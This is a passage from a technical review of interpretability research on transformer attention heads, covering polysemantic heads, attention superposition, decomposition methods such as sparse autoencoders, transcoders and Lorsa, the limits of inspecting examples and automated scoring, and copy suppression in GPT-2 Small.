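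PCA gave one continuous cloud for the answer-selection head, which didn't settle whether the head has one job or several. Luger and colleagues then multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found other markers of relevant content. These are almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the key weights bring them close to it. The same check on a year feature in the line-width head found only other year features. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, but they had studied only a handful of examples and weren't fully convinced.

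A much larger survey seems at first to agree with the GPT-2 one. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B divide their attention on passages from four novels. He sorted the attention into twelve operations by where it landed, such as the previous token, a token 17 to 64 positions back, or an earlier occurrence of the current token. He left out the roughly 60% that went to sinks, which are tokens, such as the first in the text, that heads attend to by default. The median head gave only 23% of the rest to its most common operation. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

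But Oskin's census measures where heads attend, which is little evidence of how many jobs they do. A head that only copies names would look diffuse, because the names might be 5, 30 or 100 tokens away. A head like the line-width head could look almost pure. Its attention within years and within two-part words would count as attention to the previous token, and its attention to newlines would be excluded because Oskin treats newlines as sinks. When he merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local readers, so some of the diffuseness comes from the narrow categories. The census is good evidence that few heads in this model attend to one relative position, at least on fiction.

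### One job spread over several heads

The opposite problem arises if an attentional feature, the hypothesised basic unit of attention computation, is spread across more than one head. In an invented example, two heads handle the phrases "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … on track". Head 1 attends to "keep" from "in" and "on", which adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "track". Head 2 attends to "keep" from "at" and "on", which adds 3 to the logit of "bay" and 2 to that of "track". Otherwise, each head attends to a token with a value of zero.

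| Text so far | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "track" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| keep … at | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| keep … on | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The largest logit is correct in every row. But neither head alone has "track" as its top prediction, so the third phrase appears only when the heads are combined. Someone who studied only head 1 would take it for a "mind" head that attends from "on" by mistake. In this example of attention superposition, three attentional features share two heads, and at least one of them can't be found in either head separately.

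Olah, who has worked on several of Anthropic's studies of attention, thinks that real heads can exhibit superposition, partly because of intuitions from toy models. One such model puts five units into two heads. But a toy model shows only that training can produce this arrangement under conditions the researcher chose. Luger and colleagues doubt that the existing toy models, including Anthropic's, capture anything that happens in a real language model.

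Polysemantic heads are also weak evidence for superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists them among its reasons for expecting superposition, but a head can do several jobs on its own. The paper also cites the survey of GPT-2 Small as a failure to interpret more than 90% of the model's heads. In that survey, the researchers had interpreted features for those heads and concluded that the heads had more than one job.

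### Units that can cross head boundaries

The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained already allow a unit to span heads, because a feature direction can have a large slice in any number of them. In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer, and the researchers judged about 80% of a random sample of them interpretable. When they replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 76% to 99% of the benefit it gets from that layer, compared with deleting the output.

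These features are smaller units than heads, but they led to a better description of whole heads by helping to explain why layer 5 has two induction heads. The top features for head 5.1 were active when at least two tokens in a row had matched an earlier passage. Kissane and colleagues tested this on repeated random tokens. With a single matching token, head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction would pick out, and with longer matches it gave more than 0.7. The other head, 5.5, already gave that token 0.7 with one match. They then changed one token in natural text so that a long match became a single-token match. Attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1, while head 5.5 kept an average of 0.43.

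On the "John and Mary" task, earlier researchers had found that induction heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not worked out what the signal was. The SAE features suggested that it records whether the name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the name's second mention with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, compared with deleting those outputs. When the replacement prompts only changed "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

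An attention-output SAE describes what a layer has written, however, and contains no account of where each feature came from or why the heads attended there. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to include the movement of information in the unit. They first trained a replacement for an attention layer with many more, simpler heads. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the results stayed messy, probably because of difficulties with training. They then turned to multi-token transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. In a multi-token transcoder, each feature f also has a set of numbers, ℓ_fh, that say how much it uses the attention pattern of each original head h. The prediction for position i, leaving out constants, is

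Σ_f d_f Σⱼ (Σₕ ℓ_fh Aʰᵢⱼ) a_f(xⱼ)

The function a_f measures how strongly the feature is present at the source, and d_f is the direction the feature writes at the destination. The inner bracket combines the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for this feature. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and many of them used those heads in nearly the same proportions.

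Jermyn and colleagues tested for superposition by training a version in which every feature had to use a single head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. They called this a moderate update towards attention superposition. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, because if two heads carry the same information for reasons that are clear in each, the single-head version has to represent it twice. The larger number of odd connections is harder to explain this way.

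The same caution applies to their evidence that features span layers. They trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, separately and together, and the joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features. They chose those layers for their clear induction heads, so some overlap was to be expected.

Multi-token transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, whereas Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) learns new ones. To train Lorsa, He and colleagues had it predict each attention layer's output from that layer's input in Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1-8B. Lorsa is made of small attention heads, each of which reads one direction at the source position and writes one direction at the destination. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these heads replace the 12 in each layer, and only the 64 most active at a position contribute. In Llama, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with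 128 active at a position. To save parameters, groups of 64 or 128 heads share a QK circuit.

Many of the new heads perform narrow versions of known functions. One, for example, performs induction only for the word "you", which two of the original heads do in almost equal parts. Others, in Llama, handle arithmetic. For "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In an appendix, He and colleagues count how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each new head's output in Pythia-160M. About half of the new heads needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Their main text says about 25% of the new heads are spread over several original heads, but the appendix figure of about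 half is better because it comes with a definition.

### Splitting the weights themselves

SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa all imitate a layer's output, and a good imitation can work differently from the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the model's own weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

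W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. A separate network looks at the model's activations on a text and predicts which pieces the model needs at each position. Training pushes that number down. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when the remaining pieces are weakened or removed in any combination, including combinations that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible.

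The last requirement rules out some false explanations. Suppose two pieces have large effects that cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test would count them as unused, but removing only one changes the output. The requirement also keeps the method from creating a separate piece for each text, because pieces made for other texts would interfere when left switched on.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. About 10,000 pieces were in use, with an average of 205 needed at any position. Researchers usually split the query matrix into six blocks, one per head, but here a single piece can write to all six. None of the query and key pieces in the second attention layer was confined to one head. They regard this as only weak evidence of shared computation. The format favors shared pieces because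 it penalizes one piece less than two when several heads read the same direction on the same tokens.

They therefore studied particular behaviours. One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and most of the others also attend to recent tokens to some degree. One pair of query and key pieces accounts for much of this attention across the heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query pieces had no noticeable effect. The parts of the residual stream that the heads read overlap about as much as chance would predict, so the heads seem to carry different information.

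The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, newlines and similar boundaries, and each head attends to these at its own range of distances. Another query piece, for verbs such as "is" and "seems", pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "there is". Most of that computation happens in one head, and a smaller part happens in a second.

The decomposition is not exact. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the original's loss after 8–12% of its training. When the optimiser searches for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces for 320 steps instead of 20, the divergence from the original predictions rises from 0.83 to 40, so some of those pieces matter in ways the decomposition misses. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an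 optimiser can exploit random noise from otherwise inactive parts, but they expect much better results are possible.

### Do the reports of superposition conflict?

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. Bushnaq and colleagues reported that attention units usually span several heads.

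Most of the apparent conflict comes from different standards and definitions. The 2025 evidence is statistical. It shows that a description of the layer is shorter when features may use several heads. This can be good evidence that heads share features, even though it doesn't identify a specific case. Luger and colleagues want a worked example of a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head but clear when several are examined together, like "track" in the invented table. They would also accept a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else. The group of heads that handles line breaks doesn't qualify, because each head can be interpreted separately.

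By that standard, the previous-token behaviour in the small model doesn't qualify either. Several heads share a piece of the query matrix, but examining each head on its own shows that it attends to recent tokens. Attention to punctuation comes closer, because it is a minor part of what the main previous-token head does, but another head in the layer clearly attends to punctuation. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid calling their results superposition. They reserve the word for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across, and note that a computation can span several heads without meeting this condition.

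The evidence is therefore stronger for computations that span heads than for superposition in the strict sense. Definitions alone can't settle whether strict superposition occurs, but researchers could look for it directly. If about half of all units in Pythia-160M really draw on two or more heads, some of them should be unintelligible in each head alone. A convincing case would need a unit whose combined attention follows a clear rule on new text when no single head's attention does. It would also need an experiment showing that removing the unit from all of its heads disrupts that behaviour and little else. None of these studies includes such a test.

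### Units that are complicated in themselves

Even the right units may be complex. One measure of this is a matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it uses. A QK circuit of rank one multiplies one property of the destination by one property of the source, which a sentence can usually describe. Induction needs a much higher rank, because its QK circuit has to match any token with itself and its OV circuit has to copy whichever token the head attends to.

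SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa give every unit a single output direction, so they break copying into many parts. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this word comes next by induction", including one for "board". Each feature is easy to interpret, but if the model applies one general copying rule, a list of words describes that rule poorly and gives no reason to expect it to work for other words.

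There may be no natural size for a unit. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their transcoder features by the heads they used, because features with the same attention pattern might be parts of one larger unit. The group sizes varied smoothly from small to large, with no sign of the two populations they had thought they might find: narrow features that move one piece of information and broad ones that copy a great deal.

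Attention scores are also hard to simplify. When He and colleagues gave their new heads QK circuits with fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, performance dropped sharply, even with the total number of parameters held fixed. Jermyn and colleagues could not closely reconstruct attention patterns from a reasonable number of rank-one parts. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. They suspected that rank-one parts were the limitation but could not rule out a problem with training. Adversarial parameter decomposition uses rank-one pieces, but a QK circuit is then a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, and researchers have to decide which pieces belong to the same mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster the pieces but rarely used it, because individual pieces were usually interpretable.

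Luger and colleagues think most attentional features might need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have had some success, or some might need nearly as many as a whole head. They suggest the answer-selection head as a possible example of a complicated unit with a single job. They can't yet describe that job precisely enough to test the description on new examples. Dividing the head into simpler parts would not help if its complexity comes from a single rule.

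## What can looking at examples show?

Luger and colleagues discovered the line-width head's other two functions by browsing its attention on ordinary text. No theory or measurement had suggested them. Many accounts of attention heads begin with this kind of browsing, and researchers disagree about how far to trust them before anyone runs a formal test.

### The case for looking

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, March 2024) argues that interpretability should give qualitative results the same standing as measurements. Olah and Jermyn expect a young science to start with qualitative results, since biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells.

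One reason to look at examples is that a summary number hides most of the data. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. On a graph, one is a noisy line, another is a smooth curve, and each of the other two has one point far from the rest. Average attention can hide just as much. A head that always gives half its attention to the previous token has the same average as a head that gives it all its attention half the time and none otherwise. The second head must be responding to something in the text, but the average doesn't show this.

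A number can also be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn criticise papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it with great care. The error bars cover only uncertainty about the metric's value, and the weak point is whether the metric tracks the property. They describe how their own team tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders, got promising summary statistics, and realised that these were misleading only after inspecting the features. The induction score in HeadVis has a milder form of this problem. It averages a head's attention over places where a token literally repeats, so it misses much of what a head does if the head matches words by sound or meaning.

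Their other argument is that richer observations are more likely to suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought of. A single measurement can decide between two rival theories if researchers already know that one of them is probably right. But a nineteenth-century physicist who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no experiment comparing the listed theories would have revealed the omission.

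Olah and Jermyn decide whether an observation is real by looking for what they call the signal of structure. This is a pattern that is too complex to be noise and can't come from the instrument or any source other than the object under study. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, their detail ruled out a flaw in the lens, no matter how many dull specimens he had looked at first. This kind of evidence can therefore be convincing even when it is cherry-picked.

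Ruling out other sources is harder for attention heads, because an attention pattern depends on both the head and the text. If a passage is a list of cities, even a head that attends at random will attend from city to city. Olah and Jermyn make the same point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network. Some maps look highly structured mainly because the original image is. Olah and Jermyn also acknowledge that it is very easy to fool yourself with qualitative research.

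### Plausible stories that failed

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neuron's top examples can be misleading when they come from a single dataset. BERT, a language model from Google, represents a sentence as 768 numbers in its last layer. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that gave it the highest value. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear but wrong explanation. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

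The patterns were not simply imaginary. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random draw. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in the following shares:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
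| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

The top sentences had more in common than random ones. But random directions produced shared themes as well as neurons did, so a shared theme is not evidence that the model uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which means the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the edge differ between datasets.

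The study did find some directions with a consistent meaning. For about 2% of pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose, in all four datasets. This would almost never happen by chance. Checking several datasets can therefore separate some general patterns from those specific to one dataset, although the study didn't cover attention heads.

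Testing only a few tasks can also make a component look more specialized than it is. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the results could be checked. The researchers removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and tested whether three video games, including Donkey Kong, would still start. Removing 1,565 of them made no difference, and removing 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, so it would be misleading to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

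The activity of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Another analysis recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording judged that none of this came close to explaining how the chip processes information.

This is a warning about measurement at least as much as about informal inspection, since most of the methods were quantitative and removing transistors is an intervention. It also fits Olah and Jermyn's view that the signal of structure shows only that something is there, even if nobody understands it. The chip's structure was real, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as an explanation. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating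 a single operation, because starting a game involves many at once. Prompts raise the same difficulty for language models, since processing one also involves many operations.

### Which examples to look at

Researchers usually take the cases where a head or feature is most active, draw cases at random, or draw some from every level of activity. Looking at the most active cases is the quickest way to get ideas, but the worst way to judge how often something happens.

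Suppose a description of a head is wrong in a share p of the cases where the head acts. The chance that n independent random cases contain no exception is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 random cases without an exception, the exception rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. After ten, about what fits on a screen, it could still be as high as 26%. The rule assumes that the person checking would recognise an exception and that the cases are independent, so ten cases from one document provide less evidence than ten from different documents.

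Checking a head's strongest cases, however many, does not limit how often a description of the head could fail in the other cases. A head might act a million times in a body of text, copying names in the strongest 10,000 cases and doing something else in the rest. Someone who checked only those 10,000 would find no exceptions to the description "copies names", although it is wrong 99% of the time.

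Sampling cases from every level of strength still limits the overall rate of exceptions, and it also limits the rate at each level. If a researcher divides the cases into ten equally large groups by strength and finds no exception among ten random cases from each, the overall rate of exceptions is still below about 3%. The rate within each group is below about 26%, so no group can consist mostly of exceptions. Random draws from all text are often wasteful because they include places where the head or feature is inactive. A typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages, so 3,000 random passages would probably contain no example of it.

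*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared the three methods on more than 500 SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. A language model read 40 passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation. A second model then used the explanation to judge new passages. In one test, called fuzzing, it judged whether the marked words in a passage activated the feature. Half of the test passages activated the feature, with equal numbers from each tenth of its activity range.

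The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for explanations written from the strongest examples, 0.76 for random active examples and 0.77 for examples from every activation level. An explanation of some other feature scored 0.51. The methods scored similarly but made different errors. Explanations from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages where the feature was inactive but failed more often where it was weakly active. Explanations from all levels were sometimes too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues would have missed the failures on weak activations if they had tested only on strong ones.

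Papers still differ in how they choose examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activity range, and tests the explanations on separate articles. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives its model judge only the top examples. The survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small also relied on each head's top ten features.

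Most descriptions fit only some of the cases, and then the weights given to each level matter. In this invented example, a researcher thinks that a head copies names and checks 50 random cases at each of three levels:

| Strength of the head's output | Share of all cases | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | 50 of 50 |
| Medium | 19% | 45 of 50 |
| Weak | 80% | 10 of 50 |

Weighting each level by its true share gives an overall fit of about 34% (0.01 × 100% + 0.19 × 90% + 0.80 × 20%), with a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. The strong cases alone give 100% and pooling all 150 cases gives 70%, but both figures are too high as overall estimates because they include far too many strong cases. The researcher can say that the head copies names in nearly all its strongest cases and in about a third of cases overall. The 40 weak cases that don't fit deserve a closer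 look because they may be noise or examples of a second function.

### From a hunch to a test

Luger and colleagues followed a hunch about one head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku much further than usual. The tokens that gave and received the most attention were mostly places, along with some people and teams. In one text, the head attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. They would have expected the opposite from a head that links players to their teams.

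They then wrote sentences in which one item didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list. They now hypothesized that the head avoids members of the set named by the current token, a behavior they called same-set suppression.

To test it, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all of them were in a certain country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen 20% of the time.

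This result alone doesn't rule out that the head looks for the odd one out in any list, whatever the current token is, but the head's weights provide evidence against that. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country from a short phrase naming only that country, and its key for each city from a short sentence naming only that city. After subtracting the average query and the average key, they compared directions using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. These texts contained no list, so there was no odd one out. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were slightly similar, at 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relationship. The foreign city seems to receive the most attention because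 the head pushes attention away from the others.

When the researchers returned to ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Knowing the line-width head's three jobs had been enough to recognise them in one example after another, but many of this head's examples would have needed further study before anyone could say whether they fit the pattern.

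One puzzling example partly fit the pattern. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. The tokens alone could not explain this, but QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. The Zambia feature was at "a" because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the feature there.

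Luger and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the country. With "Ivory Coast", the head gave "a" 0.87 of its attention. This fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Suppression can explain why Zambia scores lower than most other countries, but not why Ivory Coast scores so much higher, so something else must contribute to the original example.

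Evidence from new sentences, weights and a targeted change to a real text therefore strongly supports same-set suppression as one thing this head does. However, the 98% applies to sentences of one artificial form, so it doesn't measure how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text the mechanism explains. Luger and colleagues regard the mechanism as only part of what the head does even with places.

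### A description too loose to test

The answer-selection head poses the opposite problem. Luger and colleagues suspect that it has one general job, copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but they don't have a description precise enough to test. If they did, they explain, they or a model could check every example in the dataset and find the ones that don't fit.

The description "attends to relevant content" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify in advance which content is relevant. Once people know where the head attended, they can usually find a reason why that token mattered. A testable version would need a rule for picking the token without looking at the head. For instance, a person could read a text up to some point and mark the earlier word or phrase that they expect the next few words to repeat. The hypothesis would pass this test if the head attended to the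 marked words more often than other heads in the same layer did, and fail otherwise.

It is also hard to infer the rule from the features, because they differ from task to task. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for labelling sentiment. A list of each task's query and key features would describe the known cases accurately but wouldn't predict new ones. Reading more examples without a sharper hypothesis would probably not settle whether the head has one job or several.

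### Blind labels and model judges

Blind labelling makes it harder to rationalise examples after the fact. The labeller decides whether each example fits a written description without knowing whether it came from the head being studied or from a control, such as another head. Using more than one labeller also helps, because what people report depends partly on who is looking. In the BERT study, one annotator found 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and another found 1.6.

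Since people can't label millions of features, researchers increasingly use language models to write explanations and to score them. In detection, the scoring model decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In simulation, it predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from a third method, fuzzing, agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

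Fuzzing and detection can give the same explanation very different scores. One feature was active on words such as "is" in certain sentences, and its explanation described verbs that link a subject to further information. The fuzzing score was 0.9 because the judge recognised the marked verbs. The detection score was only 0.43 because almost any sentence contains such a verb, and the explanation didn't identify the sentences where the feature was active.

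Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, explanations of these SAEs' features scored about as well as those for the trained models. Many features of the random models seemed to respond to just one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe. An explanation can therefore score highly because it correctly predicts when a feature is active, even if the feature reflects nothing the model has learned.

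A feature's score also depends heavily on which examples researchers happen to draw. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored features of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but scores for individual features did not. With three of the four scoring methods, including simulation and detection, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Rewording an explanation changed simulation and detection scores little but changed fuzzing scores a lot. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting how much the results change. This matters most for anyone who uses the scores to choose features for further study.

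Test items can reveal the answer even without the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing results for GPT-2 Small. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 in passages where it was active. A simple rule that counted the marks, without using the explanation, scored 0.969, while language models given the explanation scored 0.838. Chen gave the rule an advantage by supplying the number of marks in the inactive passages, but a version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

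This means that a score of 0.84 on these items is weak evidence that the explanation is good. It doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks, and Chen found no sign that they were. In a different test, Chen cut passages at random points to remove clues about position and used a commercial model for simulation. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. Comparing the two numbers is much more informative than looking at either alone, because only the explanation differs. Chen showed that the level of a score is not very informative, but did not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

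*SAEExplainer* (2026) has a model write new texts from a feature's explanation, five that should activate the feature and five that should not, and then measures the feature's activation on them. Like the test with 185 sentences, this test is unlikely to reveal whether the feature is also active on something the explanation leaves out, because the texts are written from the explanation.

Most of these methods were built for features, which need only a description of when they are active, but a description of a head must cover both of its circuits. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) includes a method that measures how strongly a head implements each relation on a preset list, such as country to capital. The method needs no judge, but it can't find relations that aren't on the list.

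### What inspection can settle

A single example can settle some claims. One text in which the line-width head attends from "776" to "1" disproves the claim that it attends only between newlines. The attention weight in that text is calculated exactly, so it has no sampling error. Looking at examples can also show roughly how often a pattern occurs, if the researcher fixes the description first and then draws the cases at random.

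Causes are another matter. Inspection can suggest what attracts a head's attention, as the Knicks example did, but confirming it takes a further test.

Looking at attention is also more likely to find heads whose role is visible in it. Researchers had listed the "gaze heads" in a vision-language model by observing which heads attend to the comic-strip panel the model is describing. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared this list with the heads involved in each step of a similar task. Of the 16 heads active when the model reads the next panel, 11 were in the list's top 100. None of the 16 heads that determine the output language were, and the heads that bind pieces of information together appeared about as often as expected by chance. The list was accurate for one step, but the attention patterns did not reveal the others.

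## When is a mechanism the main explanation of a head?

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues made the fullest attempt to show that one mechanism accounts for most of a head's effect. They argued that L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (both numbered from zero), has one main role across the model's full training distribution.

L10H7 had puzzled researchers who studied it on narrow tasks, because it seems odd that training would produce a head that pushes against the right answer. When GPT-2 Small completes "John and Mary" sentences, L10H7 lowers the logit of the right name. Olsson and colleagues had also found heads that work against induction, by lowering the logit of the token that followed the current one last time. McDougall and colleagues argue that the right answer in both tasks happens to be a copy of something earlier in the text, but that such copies are often wrong in ordinary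 text.

### How copy suppression works

Given the text "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 Small should predict "war". But components in the earlier layers tend to copy words from the text, and by layer 10 the model is predicting "love". Researchers can see this with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate residual vector by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final one. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves "war" as the top prediction. Without the head, the model predicts "love".

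McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression by three steps: earlier components predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence, and the head lowers the token's logit. For this to work, the head's query must contain information about what the model is about to predict.

### Evidence from text and from the weights

McDougall and colleagues began with OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They mean-ablated L10H7 and looked for predictions where this raised the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of all the loss it saves. They sampled from this 5% and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

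- A token from the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before L10H7.
- The token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- The token was one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of cases qualified as copy suppression. The sample came from the top 5% of cases, which account for half the loss the head saves, so if those cases all weigh equally, copy suppression accounts for 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the total. Nobody classified the other half, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The sample also leaves out every prediction that the head makes worse. It is good evidence that copy suppression is common where the head helps most, but it can't show that copy suppression is the head's main role.

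The next evidence came from the OV circuit. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head writes when it attends fully to each token in the vocabulary. They used the output of the model's first MLP in place of the raw embedding, because later parts of GPT-2 Small rely on it more to identify tokens:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten, out of about 50,000, that the head lowered most. By chance, this would happen for about one token in 5,000. Most of the clearest exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "to".

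Real text gave a similar result. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Often another token was suppressed most, and in 90% of those cases it was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head therefore suppresses families of words, which differs slightly from the original definition.

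For the QK circuit, the query was the direction that represents a prediction of a token, and the key was an ordinary occurrence of a token:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

If the head attends to tokens that the model is predicting, each prediction should score highest with its own token. This was true for 95.72% of the vocabulary. However, GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might be matching identical tokens, whether or not the model is predicting them. As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction in the query with an ordinary occurrence of the token. The median rank of a token's own key was then between 60 and 80, compared with 1 for predictions. L3H0, a duplicate-token head, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for ordinary tokens and about 1,900 for predictions. Plain token matching is therefore an unlikely explanation.

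These calculations use artificial inputs that each represent a single token, whereas real residual vectors contain much more. When McDougall and colleagues ran the head on real text and kept only the part of each key input that identifies the token, the head's attention to the tokens it had favoured fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The weights show what the head is suited to do, but not how much of its behaviour on real text this accounts for.

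### Removing everything except copy suppression

To measure that share, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. The head's output is a sum of vectors from the source tokens, and they restricted these vectors in two ways. The QK restriction keeps only the vectors from the 5% of source tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replaces the others with their averages. The OV restriction keeps only the part of each vector that acts directly on the source token's own logit, and only if that part lowers the logit. At "and" in the example, the remaining output does little except lower the logit of "love".

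They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

D = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero if nothing changes. Averaging it over the text gives the measure

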